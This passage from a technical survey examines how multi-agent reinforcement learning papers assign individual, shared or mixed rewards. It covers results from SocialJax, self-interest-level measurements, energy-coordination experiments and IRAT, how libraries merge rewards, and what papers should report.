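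In the language-model experiments, agents trained on logical inference questions also got better at debating mathematics problems. By the third turn they answered 72.0% correctly, compared with 64.0% for the untrained model. This comparison doesn't show how much it mattered that the reward included teammates' scores. Extra reward for persuading others or for correcting one's own answer improved results only modestly. In the formulas, each agent also has its own parameters in each turn, so the results don't directly describe a single shared policy.

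*Stronger-MAS* (2025), which Zarov and colleagues list among the methods that compute advantages per agent or per turn, combines the two kinds of reward more simply. Agent $i$'s reward in turn $t$ is

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the team's reward. In the simplest version tested, the team part is 1 in every turn if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the local part is 1 if the agent's output has the right format. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that writes a valid command in a successful attempt gets 2, and a teammate that writes an invalid one gets 1.

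Two agents with valid commands get the same reward regardless of how much each contributed, so separate rewards don't necessarily reflect each agent's contribution. The fuller version uses local rewards designed for each task, such as one based on whether a move follows the shortest path. These rewards carry more information but have to be written by hand.

### Where the choice hides in a training script

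Like the libraries for games, a script for training language models can support either rule only if it records which agent earned each reward, as Avalon's design allows. The loss mask, which marks the tokens that count in training, then determines whether the update uses every agent's tokens or only the lead agent's.

An agent's advantage also depends on which returns are grouped for comparison. In the bug-fixing example, the individual advantages compare each agent's return only with returns for the same role. If a script put all four individual returns in one group, their average would be 3.5. The lead's advantages would be +4.5 and −0.5, and the specialist's −3.5 and −0.5, so training would discourage everything the specialist wrote in both attempts, mostly because the lead submits more fixes. Over many attempts these shifts largely cancel out, but they make each update noisier. A collective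 return avoids this problem because each attempt has only one return.

Agents can write very different amounts of text. If the loss adds up all tokens equally, an agent that writes 9,000 tokens has nine times the weight of one that writes 1,000, even when both have the same advantage. Averaging over each agent's tokens first would give the agents equal weight. If a paper's only description is that its agents "share a reward", readers can't tell how the agents are weighted or which of them the reward trains.

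## What changes when only the reward assignment changes, and what papers report

Most of the experiments described so far compare algorithms, team sizes or models under the same reward assignment. A few studies instead keep the game and the algorithm fixed and change whose rewards each agent learns from, although the size or frequency of the rewards often changes as well.

### Nine social dilemmas, five reward assignments

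Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. SocialJax is a suite of nine social dilemmas, mostly adapted from Melting Pot, that run on graphics processors. The researchers trained IPPO agents on individual rewards, on a common reward and on three mixtures. In a mixture, each of the $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent $i$ trains on

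$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

With seven agents and $s = 0.25$, each agent keeps 25% of what it earns and receives 12.5% of what each of the others earns. A point earned by another agent therefore adds half as much to its reward as a point it earns itself. This ratio is the weight $w$ from the first section, which is 0 for individual rewards and 1 for a common reward.

| Game | Individual ($w=0$) | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.75$ | Common ($w=1$) |
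|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
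| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Individual rewards gave the lowest return in all nine games. A common reward gave the highest return in five, and a half-weight mixture of the two ($w = 0.5$) gave the highest in the other four. The mixture's advantage over a common reward was largest in Clean Up, where agents with the mixture earned almost twice as much.

Guo and colleagues think that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier, and their behavioural data allow a rough check. Agents cleaned about 107 river tiles with the mixed reward and 110 with the common reward, so the common-reward agents were not neglecting the river. Most of their shortfall must come from when they cleaned or how well they picked apples, as we would expect if an agent gets nearly the same reward whoever picks the apple.

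The size of the rewards may also have affected the results. The mixtures redistribute rewards without changing their total, while the researchers describe a common reward as typically the sum of all agents' rewards. If they used the sum in Clean Up, rewards in the common-reward runs were seven times as large on average. Standardising advantages would remove most of that difference.

In Gift Refinement, an agent can eat a token for 1 point or give it to another agent, who receives three tokens. Guo and colleagues conclude from the low returns of the mixtures that the temptation to free-ride is especially strong in this game. But an agent that gives away a token loses 1 point and gains $3w$, so giving should increase its reward whenever $w$ is above one third, ignoring discounting. Agents with $w = 0.5$ still earned only 299, compared with 505 under a common reward. Part of that gap probably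 arises because giving is hard to learn when the benefit comes later and through another agent.

Melting Pot's 2021 comparison used agents with separate networks, so it left open whether sharing weights changes the effect of the reward. In SocialJax's published training curves, IPPO agents share one network, and the common reward usually beats individual rewards by a wide margin. SocialJax also reports repeating the training with separate networks, which gave essentially identical curves. At least in these games, the effect of the reward does not depend on whether the agents share weights.

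With the suite's own settings, a comparison of algorithms can easily become a comparison of rewards. In the published settings for Clean Up, `shared_rewards` is `False` for IPPO and `True` for MAPPO, so anyone who runs both scripts as listed will compare selfish IPPO agents with prosocial MAPPO agents. Guo and colleagues write that MAPPO's centralised critic helps to encourage prosocial behaviour, but just switching IPPO to a common reward took it from 0 to 970 in Clean Up without such a critic.

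### How much reward players must exchange

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much reward sharing a game needs. It defines the self-interest level $s^*$ as the largest fraction of their own rewards that players can keep while every player still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. In a game with $n$ players, $s^*$ ranges from $1/n$, where cooperation requires a full team reward, to 1, where no sharing is needed.

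In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose each player keeps a fraction $s$ of its payoff and gives the rest to the other. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth $3s + 3(1-s) = 3$ and defecting is worth $5s$, so cooperating is better when $s$ is below 0.6. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth $5(1-s)$ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when $s$ is below 0.8. Both conditions hold only when $s$ is below 0.6, so each player has to give away more than 40% of its payoff for cooperating to be better whatever the other does. At $s = 0.6$, the ratio of the share given away to the share kept is $w = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the shared policy still defected a third of the time at $w = 0.5$.

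Cooperation can also be partial. Willis and colleagues give the example of a public fund to which each player can contribute up to a dollar. Suppose there are four players, the fund triples the first 50 cents from each and doubles the rest, and the players split the result equally. A player who keeps more than 75% of its rewards contributes nothing. One who keeps between 50% and 75% contributes 50 cents, and one who keeps less than 50% contributes the whole dollar.

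Nobody can write down the payoffs of a game such as Clean Up, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents. They first train agents with separate networks on individual rewards, adding players one at a time. Then they lower $s$ in stages and continue training the same agents, to see when they stop behaving as they learned to in selfish training. Their estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's return, over five training runs, is not statistically worse than the best they measured.

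| Fraction each agent keeps | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, group return | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Clean Up, group return | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

This puts the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. In the recording of Clean Up after reward exchange, one agent had become a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Its only reward was its share of the other agents' rewards.

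With seven agents, keeping 25% corresponds to $w = 0.5$, which was also the best setting for Clean Up in SocialJax. The two studies agree less on harvesting. Willis and colleagues found that $w = 0.4$ was enough, but in SocialJax's open version even $w = 0.5$ reached only two thirds of the return from a common reward. The studies used different maps and growth rules, and Willis and colleagues started with agents that already knew how to harvest alone. A measured level therefore depends on both the game and how the agents learn it.

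In their third game, Externality Mushrooms, red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, and green ones reward every agent. Reward exchange did not improve the group's return, because eating green mushrooms was already the best choice for a selfish agent. Each one eaten makes more green ones grow, and the agent gets a share when others eat those. Agents trained on individual rewards without the gradual introduction of players failed to discover this and ate mostly red ones. In SocialJax's version of the game, which has different regrowth rules, moving from individual rewards to $w = 0.5$ raised the return from 232 to 415. The result from Willis and colleagues shows that such an improvement does not necessarily mean the agents' interests conflicted, since the extra reward may just have made a good policy easier to find.

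### The same switch helps one algorithm and hurts another

The master's thesis *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods* (Atrazhev, University of Alberta, 2023) compares individual and joint rewards in Level-Based Foraging, the food-collecting game from EPyMARL's benchmark. The table gives the highest average returns over ten training runs in two tasks where agents see only two squares in each direction. A return of 1 means the agents collected all the food.

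| Algorithm | Two agents who must lift together: individual | Joint | Three agents who may lift alone: individual | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| MAPPO | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| IA2C | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| MAA2C | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Joint rewards hurt both versions of PPO and helped both versions of advantage actor-critic. The table leaves out VDN and QMIX, which need a single team reward.

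The two-agent task is more revealing because both agents must lift every item, so selfish and prosocial agents want the same thing. IPPO's drop from 0.95 to 0.63 therefore has to come from the learning process, not from a change in incentives. Atrazhev suggests that with joint rewards PPO's critic settles too early and the policy gets stuck, while the greater variance of individual rewards keeps it exploring but disrupts actor-critic training. Atrazhev also tuned the algorithms separately for each reward type. This is a fair way to find out how well each combination can do, but settings such as the learning rate may differ between the columns along with the reward.

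Atrazhev then moved to CityLearn, a simulation in which each agent controls the battery of one house, using data from five Californian homes. The "individual" reward in this experiment is already partly shared. It adds the house's own savings to the savings of the whole district, and the district includes the house. For house $i$ with savings $x_i$,

$$r_i = \max\Big(x_i + \sum_{j} x_j,\; 0\Big).$$

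When the total is positive, a house's own savings count twice and a neighbour's count once, which is the same as $w = 0.5$. So this experiment compares half-weight sharing with joint rewards and has no selfish agents.

The scores below are ratios to the same houses without batteries, and lower is better.

| Algorithm | Electricity cost: individual | Joint | Carbon emissions: individual | Joint | Daily peak: individual | Joint |
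|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 1.371 | 1.363 | 1.485 | 1.464 | 1.426 | 1.458 |
| IA2C | 1.384 | 1.329 | 1.503 | 1.502 | 1.469 | 2.361 |
| MAPPO | 1.378 | 1.351 | 1.522 | 1.417 | 1.606 | 1.525 |
| IPPO | 1.234 | 1.196 | 1.460 | 1.417 | 2.070 | 2.528 |

Joint rewards did at least slightly better than individual rewards with all four algorithms on cost and emissions, the only two things the reward function measures. Atrazhev concludes that individual rewards were better for every algorithm except MAPPO, but gives most weight to peaks and sudden changes in demand, which are side effects that neither reward discourages.

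None of this is strong evidence about batteries, because every score is above 1, which means the trained agents did worse than having no battery. A simple fixed schedule beat them all. One reason may be that the reward cannot go below zero, so an agent that wastes money receives 0, the same as for leaving the battery alone.

### When the two rewards measure different things

A comparison can also go wrong because the team reward is not computed from the individual ones. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study games in which the environment returns $N + 1$ rewards for $N$ agents, a frequent one for each agent and a separate, rare one for the team. In football, the team might be rewarded for goals and each player for passes, shots and tackles.

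The experiments include agents that learn only from individual rewards, only from the team reward, or from the sum of the two, in particle games, a walking task and Google's football simulator. If agents trained on individual rewards learn faster than those trained on the team reward, the reason could be that they get feedback more often. If they win fewer matches, the reason could be that passing is a poor proxy for winning. Neither result would be strong evidence about selfishness, since a team reward for every pass by any player would share both properties.

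Wang and colleagues' method, IRAT, avoids choosing between the individual and team rewards by training two policies for each agent. One learns from the individual reward and plays the training games, while the other learns from the team reward using recordings of those games. Early in training, a penalty keeps the team policy close to the individual one, so it picks up basic skills. Later that penalty fades and another pulls the individual policy towards the team policy. Only the team policy plays in the final tests. The researchers report that IRAT clearly outperforms the simpler baselines, even when the individual rewards are misleading.

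### One experiment, four combinations of code

Suppose a paper reports training three agents with PPO and shared weights on `simple_spread`. That description fits four combinations of environment and reward handling. The environment might be OpenAI's original or the PettingZoo version, which is now in MPE2. The training code might keep the rewards it receives separate, as RLlib and TorchRL do, or add them up, as EPyMARL does by default.

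In the step from the PettingZoo section, agents A and B are touching, C is touching neither, and the landmark term is −2. The table shows C's reward for this step, assuming default settings.

| Environment | Training code | Reward that trains C | Part due to A and B's collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PettingZoo or MPE2 | Keeps rewards separate | −1 | 0 |
| PettingZoo or MPE2 | Sums rewards | −4 | −1 |
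| OpenAI's original | Keeps rewards separate | −11 | −2 |
| OpenAI's original | Sums rewards | −33 | −6 |

C's update leaves out the other agents' penalties only in the first combination. The collision can still change C's behaviour there because all three agents use the same weights, but the penalty counts only against the actions that A and B took. In the second combination, the training code spreads the penalty to all three agents. In the third, the environment does this before the training code receives any rewards. In the fourth, the environment adds up the rewards, and then the training code adds up three copies of the total.

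The last three rows describe the same objective at different scales, apart from the constant penalty in OpenAI's version. Agents in those rows should take the shortcut from the earlier example, accepting one collision for better coverage, while an agent in the first row should not. All four papers could truthfully describe their method in the same words. A reader who assumed RLlib always trains selfish agents would be wrong about the third.

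### Why the scores don't reveal the objective

A score measures how agents behave after training, and agents trained on different objectives can behave the same way. In SocialJax's Coop Mining, all four settings with some reward sharing gave returns between 726 and 741, so a reader couldn't tell from a reported return of 730 which of them a paper had used.

Like summed return, other common metrics don't show whose reward an agent learned from. Per-capita return carries the same information as summed return when the number of agents is fixed, and win rate carries less because it only records who won. Reporting each agent's return separately makes it easier to spot an agent that does badly, but an agent can also earn less than its teammates because it is prosocial.

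The scores can also differ when the behaviour is identical. If the `simple_spread` step above repeated for 25 steps, the agents' returns in PettingZoo would total −100 and average −33.3. In OpenAI's version, the agents' returns would total −825. Someone comparing −825 in one paper with −100 in another might conclude that one algorithm was eight times worse than the other.

### What the 2022 protocol asks for

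Researchers already know that missing details make results hard to compare. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues examined 75 papers published since 2016 and found widely different scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft maps. On the map MMM2, game version and training length explained some of the variation, but papers that matched on both still reported different scores. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty.

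The choice of maps alone could change a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data and confirmed that QMIX beat VDN over all 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, two from each difficulty level, the two algorithms performed equally well.

Their protocol recommends ten training runs, testing at fixed intervals and standard statistical tools. According to its summary list, authors should report all hyperparameters, code-level optimisations, computing requirements and framework details, and publish their code and raw data. The list has no separate item for reward assignment. The protocol is for cooperative games with shared rewards, where its designers say researchers need to track only one return.

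An author who follows the list carefully would probably report EPyMARL's `common_reward`, which looks like a hyperparameter, but could easily leave out a reward rule inside the environment or a wrapper that sums rewards. The protocol partly covers rules inside the environment by urging environment designers to publish exact configuration instructions. Public code covers both the rules and the wrappers if it includes the exact version of every package.

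One of the protocol's calculations also depends on how the code records rewards. To combine results from several tasks, it rescales each algorithm's return $G$ on a task to

$$\frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all the algorithms in the comparison. Suppose there are two algorithms whose agents behave identically in `simple_spread`, but one program logs the total of −100 and the other logs the average of −33.3. The first algorithm would score 0 and the second 1. This can't happen in a game where all the code logs one team reward, which is the case the protocol had in mind.

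### What a paper has to state

The six papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed so far are a small sample. Guo and colleagues, Willis and colleagues, Piche and colleagues, and the Avalon-M1 paper all state the rule that turns rewards into each agent's training signal. Panda and colleagues describe their team reward in detail. The description of DeepSeek's experiments lists the parts of the team's reward but not which agents' text the reward is applied to in training.

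This sample almost certainly makes reporting look better than it is. All six papers either study reward assignment or introduce their own environment or system, so their authors had a reason to describe the rewards. Authors who test a new algorithm on a library's defaults have less reason to, and may not know what the defaults are. Even SocialJax leaves gaps, because it specifies shared weights for its training curves but not for its table of returns, and the phrase "typically the total" does not establish how large the common reward was.

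A reader can work out the objective from five facts:

- **The environment:** its package and version, and any setting that affects rewards, such as `local_ratio`.
- **Merging:** whether a wrapper or the training code combines rewards, over which agents, and by what formula.
- **Policies:** which agents share weights, whether each can tell which agent it is, and which agents' actions training updates.
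- **Advantages:** whether the code standardises rewards or advantages, and whether it does so for each agent or over all of them together.
- **Scores:** whether reported returns are totals or averages, and whether they use the original rewards or the merged ones.

For the `simple_spread` experiment, this takes a few lines in an appendix. They could cover the policy (three agents share one PPO policy, and each observes its own index), the environment (`simple_spread_v3` from a stated release of MPE2, with `local_ratio=0.5` and no curriculum), the reward assignment (the code sums the three rewards before it computes advantages, then standardises the advantages over all agents), and the reported returns (totals of the original individual rewards).
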